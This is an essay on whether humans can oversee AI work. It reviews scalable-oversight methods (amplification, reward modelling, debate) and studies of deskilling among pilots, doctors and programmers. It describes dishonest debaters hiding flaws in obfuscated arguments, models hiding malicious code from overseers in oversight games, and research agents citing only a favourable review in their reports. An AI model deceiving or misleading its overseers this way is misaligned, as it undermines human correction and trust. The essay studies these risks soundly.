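In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 write papers answering them. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions and were best placed to judge the agents' papers, which they reviewed as they would a conference submission.

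The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but they abandoned their best ideas after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few signals inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

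The study is good evidence that people who have worked on a question can confidently reject a poor answer to it. It provides little evidence about whether they can tell a sound answer from a poor one, because both papers they reviewed were poor. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. No one without their experience reviewed the same papers, so the study cannot show how much their months of work helped.

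Reviewers who did not do the work themselves are not very reliable judges of it. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. The reviewers were researchers in the general area who spent a few hours reading other people's work. In 2025, one of three AI-written papers submitted by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold in peer review at a conference workshop. Workshops are easier to get into than main conferences, so this result is only loosely comparable to the NeurIPS experiments.

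### Knowing a field without practising it

Some people judge a field well without having worked in it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the field as its members do. People gain interactional expertise by spending a long time with those members. A good science journalist or the manager of a large research project may have it without being able to run the experiments.

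Collins tested this on himself. He was not a physicist, but he had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. He and a gravitational-wave physicist both answered seven questions about the field, and nine researchers in that field tried to tell from the answers which one was the physicist. Seven of the researchers were unsure, and two chose Collins.

This is encouraging for human oversight because it suggests that people can judge work they could not have done themselves. But the test showed only that Collins could answer questions like a physicist, which a person might do without being able to spot the flaw in a new paper. He also learned through many years of conversation with practising physicists. If AI systems did the physics, someone like him would have fewer practitioners to learn from. They could talk to the AI systems, but then much of their idea of good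 work would come from the systems whose work they were meant to judge.

How well a person can judge work depends on what they know as well as how much. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model of a person and an AI system handling 25 equally common types of case. The AI system solves 20 of them and always fails on the other five. The person learns either by using the AI's answers or by attempting each case before seeing the AI's answer. Learning stops when the person can solve 17 of the 25 types (68%) alone.

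| How the person learned | Types known, of the 20 the AI solves | Types known, of the 5 it fails | Accuracy without AI | Share of the AI's failures the person can solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the AI's answers | 16 | 1 | 68% | 20% |
| By attempting cases first | 14.3 on average | 2.7 on average | 68% | 54% |

Both people would get the same mark in an examination, but the one who attempted cases first can correct more than twice as many of this AI system's failures. Heydari gives each person one unit for a correct case and subtracts 0.06 for the effort of working it out independently. Someone who learned from the AI's answers then scores 0.78 a case by working independently, slightly less than the 0.80 from simply accepting the AI's answers. Someone who attempted cases first scores about 0.85. A manager who looked only at what review currently added would drop human review by the first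 person and keep it by the second.

These results come from a model, not from measurements of real people, and they depend in particular on the assumption that a person who relies on the AI's answers learns nothing about the cases it gets wrong. If people learned as much about those cases with the AI as without it, the difference would disappear. Independent learners also spent more effort to gain their knowledge, although they needed fewer cases on average to reach 68% (about 27, compared with 42).

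An update can make an experienced reviewer less useful even if it leaves the AI system's overall accuracy unchanged. When Heydari replaces the AI system with another that is also right 80% of the time but fails on different cases, the independent learner's advantage shrinks. It disappears when four of the five failures are on new cases, and when all five are, the other person has the advantage.

### Splitting the question

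AI systems can also help people judge the work. One of the earliest proposals for this kind of scalable oversight was iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly, such as whether a training scheme raised wages. They split it into easier ones: how the scheme chose its participants, how complete the wage records are, and what happened to similar people who did not take part.
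2. The current AI model answers each of these.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly.
5. The person moves on to harder questions and uses the improved model to answer the parts.

Each round is meant to produce a model that can do alone what a person and several copies of the previous model could do together. If the person judges each small step well, nobody has to judge the whole answer to the hard question.

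The person's competence matters most when they split the question and combine the answers. If they do not think to ask the model how many people dropped out of the training scheme, it learns in step 4 to ignore dropouts. They also have to notice when an answer is wrong or two answers conflict. If the model reports that participants' wages rose by 8% and those of similar people by 7%, the person has to realise that the scheme probably accounts for only about one percentage point of the 8% rise.

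Some work may not split into pieces that its judges can handle. Carlsmith imagines a large team of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory. He doubts they would succeed, even if someone broke the job into many small tasks and AI systems debated the relevant points for them. He suspects that human string theorists could be in the same position with superhuman research. He thinks that judging work at the level of the best human experts should be substantially easier, and that this would be enough for AI systems to be very useful in alignment research.

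### Rating with help, and debate

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help a person rate another system's work. Developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an output, then use its predictions as scores when they train an agent. If the agent's task is to write a novel, people would take far too long to read and rate thousands of drafts. So developers first train simpler agents, in the same way, to summarise a plot, check the grammar or describe how a character develops. The person rates each draft with the help of these agents.

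This relies on people at every level. They have to rate the plot summaries well enough to train the summariser, then decide which aspects of a novel to ask about and how to weigh them. A person with poor literary judgement may reward dull novels even if the summaries are accurate. Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The mathematics manuscripts example suggests that whether this is true depends heavily on the evaluator's tools.

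In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested instead that two AI systems argue for opposite answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments, while a person decides which made the better case. The judge doesn't have to examine the whole subject. If one debater claims that a program is secure and the other claims that it stores passwords where anyone can read them, the judge may need to check only a few lines of code. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. In an idealised mathematical model with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short calculations can settle a far larger class of questions by listening to a debate than by reading a proof from one party.

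The judge still has to decide the last point correctly, and the debaters may never reach a point that the judge can decide. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing a mistake that the honest debater cannot find, despite knowing that the conclusion is wrong. The judge then sees a detailed argument from one debater and an unsupported objection from the other. A judge who knows the field may still doubt the conclusion, but one who doesn't has no independent reason to reject it.

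### What the experiments found

The experiments published with the 2018 proposals contained very little human judgement. Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network, with a short program in place of the person. The model learned about as well as one trained directly on the correct answers. In Irving and colleagues' debate experiment, the judge was an image classifier that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was 88.9% accurate when two opposing AI debaters chose the pixels and 59.4% accurate when the pixels were chosen at random. The experiments showed that the methods could work with a reliable judge, but did not test whether people are reliable enough.

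In a later study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about a story they were not allowed to read. Two AI models that could see the text argued for different answers and supported them with quotations. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The improvement is large, but the judges lacked access to the story more than they lacked competence. Most of them could presumably have answered the questions after reading it, whereas a manager who has to approve a proof in number theory could not judge the proof just by reading it.

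Salman Rahman and colleagues came closer to testing competence in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They asked people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, and people sceptical of those beliefs, to judge factual claims about the subject. Judgements were about 10% more accurate overall when people listened to two AI systems argue opposite sides than when they consulted a single AI adviser. The improvement was 15.2% among those with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% among the sceptics, whose judgements were less accurate to begin with.

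Some kinds of assistance make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better judges of it. Heydari cites a 2021 experiment in which people accepted more of an AI system's recommendations when it explained them, but were no better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate, as defined earlier, both fell. Heydari also cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did much better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. A weak judge may therefore add errors to a strong system's work.

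In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues examined how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play games in which one system tried to catch another that was deceiving it, for example by hiding a malicious feature in code. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. They measured the gap between the weakest and strongest systems in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger of two chess players would expect to score about 91%, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the malicious code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further with stronger systems.

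Those figures come from models playing games, so they do not show how likely human oversight of a real system is to fail. But they suggest that the success of oversight depends heavily on the kind of task, and that a chain of overseers can fail even when each supervises a system only slightly stronger than itself.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A simpler way to strengthen a weak judge is to add more reviewers. Suppose an AI system's work contains 1,000 faults, and each of three AI reviewers catches 80% of them. If their errors are independent, each misses a fifth of whatever the others miss, so the number of faults that escape all three is

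1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8.

If the three reviewers have identical blind spots, they all miss the same 200 faults, and the second and third add nothing. But whether or not their blind spots are identical, a manager would see three approvals, each from a reviewer with an 80% hit rate.

Adding reviewers helps much less if they share even some blind spots. Suppose three reviewers check work with 1,000 faults. None of them can see 100 of the faults, and each independently catches 800 of the other 900, for a hit rate of 80%. Together they miss the 100 faults that none can see and, on average, about one of the others. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would reduce the total from about 101 to about 100, and adding more could not bring it below 100.

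Real AI models do not make errors independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. The overlap is probably greater when the reviewer is a second copy of the model that did the work.

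When reviewers disagree, someone has to decide which to believe. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study sent their drafts to several AI reviewers. A separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never accepted one in fifteen rounds of revision, while an outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The AI reviewers also found many of the flaws that the human experts later considered decisive, but listed them among numerous minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. Kirgis and colleagues add that, because both papers deserved rejection, nobody can tell whether the strict reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

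A human reviewer who misses 20% of faults, but different ones from those the AI systems miss, may therefore be more useful than several more AI reviewers. If that person could catch half of the 100 faults that the AI reviewers cannot, only 50 would get through. Heydari's independent learner had this advantage over the person who learned from the AI's answers.

### If the person at the base gets worse

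The case for iterated amplification resembles a proof by induction. At the start, a competent person can judge simple work. In each later round, if the current model is reliable, the same person can use it to judge slightly harder work and so produce a reliable next model. If every step holds, the process can continue a long way. But the argument assumes that the person is as competent in the tenth round as in the first, and the rounds may be years apart. Experiments on people can test whether their skill declines when AI systems do more of the work.

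A rough calculation shows how much a decline could matter. Suppose a person splits each question into five smaller ones, and the first model learns to answer as well as a person working alone. The second-round model then replaces six steps of human judgement: one to split the question and combine the answers, and one for each of the five answers. The third-round model replaces 1 + 5 × 6 = 31. Assume for simplicity that errors are independent and any error makes the final answer wrong. If people get 1% of steps wrong, the third-round model is right about 73% of the time (0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73).

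If the error rate rises to 2% in the second round and 4% in the third, the result falls only to about 67%, because 25 of the 31 steps come from the first round, when people were still good at the work, and the model has preserved their judgement. This is an advantage of training models on human decisions, since a well-trained model retains a skill even after its users lose it. In practice, people would also catch some mistakes by asking the same question in different ways, so all these percentages are probably too pessimistic for a careful system.

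The preserved judgement covers only the kinds of question that people faced when they gave it. If the work changes, as medicine does with new diseases and security with new forms of attack, developers have to start again with the people they have at the time. If those people make mistakes in 4% of steps, the third model is right only about 28% of the time. Developers will probably not notice how bad that is, because the people who test the new model have the same gaps in knowledge as the people who trained it.

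## Does judgement weaken when people stop doing the work?

Judgement probably does weaken, but the evidence is clearer for people learning a skill than for experienced people losing one. People who let AI do the work while they learn usually do worse when they later work without it. The evidence on experienced workers consists mainly of a small flight-simulator experiment and a disputed hospital study. Most researchers have tested whether people can still do the work rather than whether they can tell good work from bad.

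### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how automating an industrial plant changes its operators' work. The engineers regard people as unreliable, so they give the computer every task they know how to automate. The operators keep the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong. They no longer do the routine work, so they lose the practice it gave them.

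Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators change a setting, they make a few small adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overcorrect, and the process swings above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so someone who has only watched the plant for years may have become a beginner again. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged correction. They usually have to take over in an emergency, which takes more skill than normal operation.

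Operators also need to work out what has gone wrong, and for that they must know how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argues that people learn this only by trying things and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. They forget what they are taught in a classroom if they don't practise it. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have the same skills.

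Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer hasn't had that preparation and must act on very little information.

If the operator only watches and calls an expert when necessary, the expert may be out of practice too. Nobody can watch a screen on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour without losing concentration. An alarm can help, but someone has to notice if it fails. Bainbridge's most serious objection is that engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asked the operator to check those decisions. She calls this "an impossible task" and asks how human judgement that was not good enough to make the decisions can be good enough to decide which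 to accept.

That conclusion is too strong for AI systems in general, because people can sometimes check an answer they could not have found, as with Lean proofs. Bainbridge was also writing about real-time control. Someone reviewing a contract can usually spend an afternoon on it, so they can catch up on the current situation more easily than a pilot can. Her point about knowledge applies better to the top of a delegation chain, since extra time does not restore what a reviewer has forgotten.

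### Bias, lost awareness and lost skill

People who work with automated systems may miss faults through automation bias, loss of awareness or loss of skill. These problems have different remedies, though writers often treat them as one. For example, a doctor who reads scans with software that marks suspicious areas may miss an unmarked abnormality because she trusts the software too much, has stopped following the scan closely, or has lost some of her skill at reading scans.

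| Effect | What happens | What would restore her judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The software marks nothing, and she passes over a shadow that she would have noticed on her own | Reading the scan before she sees the software's answer |
| Lost awareness | She takes over a patient's care halfway through and doesn't know what the software has already ruled out | Time with the records |
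| Lost skill | Rested, informed and working without the software, she misses a shadow that she would have caught three years ago | Practice, perhaps for months |

Automation bias can affect people whose skills are intact. The World Economic Forum article mentions classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots could have caught a system's error by checking information in front of them. They erred about 55% of the time. The studies tested the pilots' judgement, since they had to decide whether to believe the system, but did not show that the pilots had lost any ability.

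To detect lost skill, researchers have to test people without AI and compare the result with an earlier test. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the change as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is what a person can do unaided at the start and K₁ is what they can do unaided after a period of using AI. A separate quantity, Y, is the quality of the work they produce with AI. Employers usually see only Y, which may rise while K falls. A good test of K₁ also has to come some time after people last used AI, because someone who has just stopped may be tired or may still expect help. And it needs a comparison group, since people's scores can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

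### Airline pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. All had once learned to fly on basic instruments alone, but only two still practised it even occasionally.

The pilots' hand-flying was slightly rusty. As they approached the airport area on basic instruments, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots and 10% of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, compared with 8% and 2% on full automation. The differences were not statistically significant.

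The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and selects the next step, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven were miles off the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Nearly all could still operate the old radio navigation equipment. Their mistakes came mostly from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

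These exercises measured how well pilots did the work, but another came closer to measuring their judgement. The researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments or sets of instruments give false readings. Pilots said something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but they were less good at following it up. With a faulty altimeter, only 11 of the 16 checked the other altimeters, and 12 followed the false reading until they had strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who did not cross-check. Reviewers with the same weakness might notice something odd about a report and still approve it.

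The experiment does not show that these pilots had got worse, because they had not taken the same tests earlier in their careers. It also had no comparison group of pilots who routinely flew without automation. Casner and colleagues rely partly on a 1971 study that trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Those pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight. This supports the idea that mental skills fade faster than physical ones, which is a concern for approvers because their work is almost entirely mental.

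Some of the pilots' trouble may have come from lost awareness or poor attention. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated, and that their skills had faded as a result. The correlation could also arise because some people are less attentive than others, with or without automation.

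### Colonoscopists

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known field study of experienced workers. It covers 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the researchers could compare how the doctors performed without it before and after they had begun to use it.

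In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months or so after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software (145 of 648). That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

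The detection rate measures something close to judging, because the doctor has to recognise an adenoma on a screen, but they also have to guide the camera and withdraw it slowly enough to see everything. The rate also depends on how many patients had adenomas, which nobody knows, so it can't show what share of affected patients the doctors caught. Suppose 40% of patients had an adenoma before the software arrived, and the doctors found one in 71% of those patients. That gives a detection rate of 28.4%. The rate would fall to 22.4% if the doctors found adenomas in only 56% of affected patients, or if they were as good as ever but only about 32% of patients had adenomas.

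The researchers still found a clear drop after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out that other changes caused it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections: the two groups of patients differed, the study had only 19 doctors, and it did not report how long they took to withdraw the camera. The number of adenomas found per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but not by a statistically significant amount. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, hardly changed.

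Two other details make me doubt that the whole drop was lost skill. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so the doctors may have been more hurried. And when the doctors used the software in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it before. The software may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the detection rates both with and without it.

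The fall was also very uneven. Among the five women doctors, the detection rate dropped by 15.1 percentage points, from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it dropped by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they started highest, and the researchers acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. If so, they were also unlikely to lose decades of skill after a few months of using software that was often switched off. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused without AI, and they cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they merely expected AI support. This effect could still harm patients, but it might reverse much faster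 than a loss of skill.

The same field has also produced contrary evidence. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results "a reassuring signal" about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work for periods with and without AI. Such trials would help separate the software's effect from changes in patients and workload.

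### Programmers learning a new library

Learners are easier to study than experts because an experiment can begin before they have the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

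The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also report a 17% difference, but their figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. Either way, the effect is fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished only slightly faster, and that difference could have been due to chance.

This experiment is more relevant to approvers than most, because Shen and Tamkin chose their questions with the supervision of AI-written code in mind. They tested debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding, but not code writing. They define debugging as the ability to identify and diagnose errors, which is very close to what a reviewer needs. The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and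 had to fix them, which probably taught them what Trio errors look like.

The researchers had not planned to compare question types, so that comparison was exploratory. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what either group remembered a month later. The participants were learning something new, so the lower scores show that they learned less, not that they lost skills they already had. A programmer who already knew Trio well might lose no skill by using AI for an hour.

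### Essays, mathematics and puzzles

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, attracted far more attention. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain moves together. In a later session, 18 participants swapped conditions, so that those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

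The study measured people during a task and did not test whether they could judge an essay. Lower connectivity during an easier task isn't evidence of lasting damage. In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the results. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke compares the study's design with Shen and Tamkin's and questions whether their paper proves that AI makes people slower and dumber. Shen and Tamkin's paper is still more useful for this question because it tested what people knew afterwards.

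Larger experiments have found similar effects on unaided work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu and colleagues gave some of 1,222 participants AI help with mathematics or reading comprehension and then took it away. After 10 to 15 minutes of help, these participants did worse on their own than those who had never had any, and gave up more often. That is too short a time to lose the ability to do arithmetic, so the result probably reflects lower effort more than lost skill. The study measured how well people did tasks rather than how well they judged work, although a reviewer who gives up early will also miss faults.

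Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after they had access to AI, and varied the penalty for asking for help. Participants asked more often when the penalty was small, and those who asked did worse once they lost access. People who did more of their own reasoning improved more, even in a statistical model that estimated each person's initial ability separately to account for the possibility that weaker solvers might ask more often. Predicting how people would do alone from their scores with AI also gave estimates that were too high. A manager who judged trainees by their AI-assisted work would likewise overestimate how well they could work alone.

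Evidence of longer-lasting effects is harder to find, but Fan cites one study. Barcaui had 120 students study either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. The delay rules out tiredness or a temporary drop in effort after using AI as explanations. As with the programmers, this result is about learning, and the test measured what students knew, not whether they could find someone else's mistakes.

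### When people got better

Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after computers overtook them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found this by using a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became better.

Some of the improvement may have come from memorising openings the programs often play, and the data cannot show exactly how each player trained. But the result is strong evidence that people need not get worse at something because a machine is better at it. Professional Go players can study with a program and find out where they went wrong, but they still have to choose every move themselves in competition. The study measured how well people played, though choosing a move also involves judging several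 possible moves, so it is more relevant to approvers than a test of typing would be.

AI has also raised people's unaided skill in experiments, as Fan reports. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it under supervision. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. Participants improved by almost one standard deviation, across most of the measured aspects of the skill. Both experiments measured how well people did a task themselves, not how well they judged work done by others.

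In a trial with 117 people, ChatGPT improved the essays they wrote with it but made no detectable difference to how much they learned. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says that earlier technologies provide a large body of evidence against a general loss of skill. This evidence is a good reason not to assume that every new tool weakens its users, but it is less reassuring about tools that can do the whole task, since a student who uses a calculator still has to decide what to calculate.

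### Who does the thinking

The good and bad results differ mainly in how much of the thinking people did themselves. In the clearest test, Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. Students given a GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more problems in practice than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without it. Other students used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They solved 127% more problems in practice than those without AI, and their exam scores showed no detectable loss.

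The researchers chose at random which students got hints, so the design of the tool probably caused the difference. But students who got hints did no better than those who had practised alone, and the hints could have done a small amount of harm that the researchers didn't detect.

Shen and Tamkin looked for similar differences among the programmers who could use AI. They watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers by how they had used it.

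| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

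People who asked the AI only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and learned much more. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code scored lowest. This is a little worrying because AI systems in delegation chains increasingly do the checking as well. But the groups are tiny, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that nobody has formally tested the differences between them. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so more capable or curious people may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway.

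The same doubt applies to other experiments. The gains in Contractor and Reyes's study were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. This pattern is consistent across different tasks and agrees with older research, which found that people often remember more when practice is harder. But as Fan points out, no experiment has randomly assigned how much of the thinking people do. Researchers can assign a tool that gives hints, but a student may still click through them without thinking.

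Requiring more effort does not always help, either. Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Students revised their work in 12.1% of cases when they received only questions to reflect on, and in 27.5% when they also received specific advice. Beginners who don't know what to do with a question may ignore it.

Someone at the top of a delegation chain usually receives a finished product, much like the students who were given solutions. The person delegating could instead ask the AI systems why they chose one method over another, or predict the result before reading it. That is partly their choice, but doing it for every piece of work reduces the time that delegation saves.

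### Tests of judging itself

Researchers have rarely tested whether using AI makes people worse at telling good from bad. In the most direct attempt, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) showed 67 people news headlines with pictures, half real and half fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI system that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items without it.

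Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while people had the AI. On the new items that followed, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and almost all of the decline was on fakes. If we treat fakes as faulty items, the hit rate (the share of fakes caught) fell by about 26 points over the month on the study's fitted trend, while the false-alarm rate (the share of genuine items called fake) barely changed.

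Another of the study's measurements casts doubt on whether that is deskilling. At the start of each session, when participants had not used the study's AI for two weeks, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point gain. The data are therefore compatible with a serious loss of skill or with none. Rani and colleagues think the larger drop after AI use came at least partly from short-term dependence or fatigue. The study also had no control group, so some of the decline might have happened to anyone who judged headlines for a month.

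The researchers had also removed the items that the AI got wrong in testing. Participants therefore learned to rely on a system that was nearly always right, and never practised catching its mistakes, which is an approver's main job.

Two other works deal more directly with people's judgement of AI. In a study described in *Brainrot* (2026), knowledge workers who learned new skills with generative AI were worse at answering technical questions about those skills and at identifying the AI's limitations, but more confident in what it could do. An approver with the same combination would do the least checking where it was most needed. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people three times, claims that their competence at verifying AI's answers had eroded, but its figures appear to measure their confidence in verifying, not how well they did it. Lower confidence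 might even be a good sign if they had been overconfident before.

The studies of doing are still relevant, because doing and judging require some of the same knowledge. Someone who can't find their own position on a chart is unlikely to notice that a computer has got it wrong. But the danger to approvers may be smaller than these studies suggest, because approvers continue to practise judging after they stop producing work. An experienced editor who hasn't written an article for years may still be very good at spotting a weak one.

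Approving work probably preserves judgement better when the approver gets feedback. Bainbridge argued that operators' knowledge develops through use and through learning whether their actions worked. An editor hears from readers and colleagues about mistakes that got through, but an approver may never hear about them, like the buyers of expert work described earlier.

None of these experiments tested that directly. To do so, researchers could take experienced programmers who are equally good at finding planted bugs and randomly assign some to write code for a year and others only to approve code written by AI systems. After a few weeks in which nobody used AI, the researchers would test everyone on new bugs, still without AI, and count how much sound code each group wrongly rejected. A third group could approve code and be told about every fault they missed, which would show whether any loss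 came from no longer writing code or from never learning of their mistakes.

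## When does lost skill lead to still more delegation?

Lost skill leads to more delegation when people decide how much to hand over by comparing their own results with an AI system's. Someone who delegates gets less practice and becomes worse at the work, so the AI's results look better by comparison and they delegate more. In mathematical models, some people enter this spiral and others don't, depending on how skilled they are, how much they already delegate and how good the AI is. Experiments support some of the steps, but the complete spiral remains a prediction.

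### Skill and delegation as two equations

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who does a long series of similar tasks, such as translating contracts. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0 (the level of someone who never practises) to 1 (the best possible). They hand a share p of the tasks to an AI system with skill θa. (Earlier formulas used p for the share of faulty items.) The quality lost on each task is (1 − skill)², which is 0.25 for a translator with skill 0.5 and 0.04 for an AI system with skill 0.8. The loss can also include time and effort, in which case a system that saves both counts as more skilled than its accuracy alone would suggest.

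The person's skill changes at the rate

θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δ·p·θ].

The square brackets contain a learning term, (1 − p)(1 − θ), and a forgetting term, Δ·p·θ. People practise only on the tasks they keep, and they learn more from each one when they have more left to learn. Forgetting grows with the share of tasks they delegate and with the skill they have to lose. Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end. Huang and Vishnoi do not claim that people learn in exactly this way.

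Delegation changes at the rate

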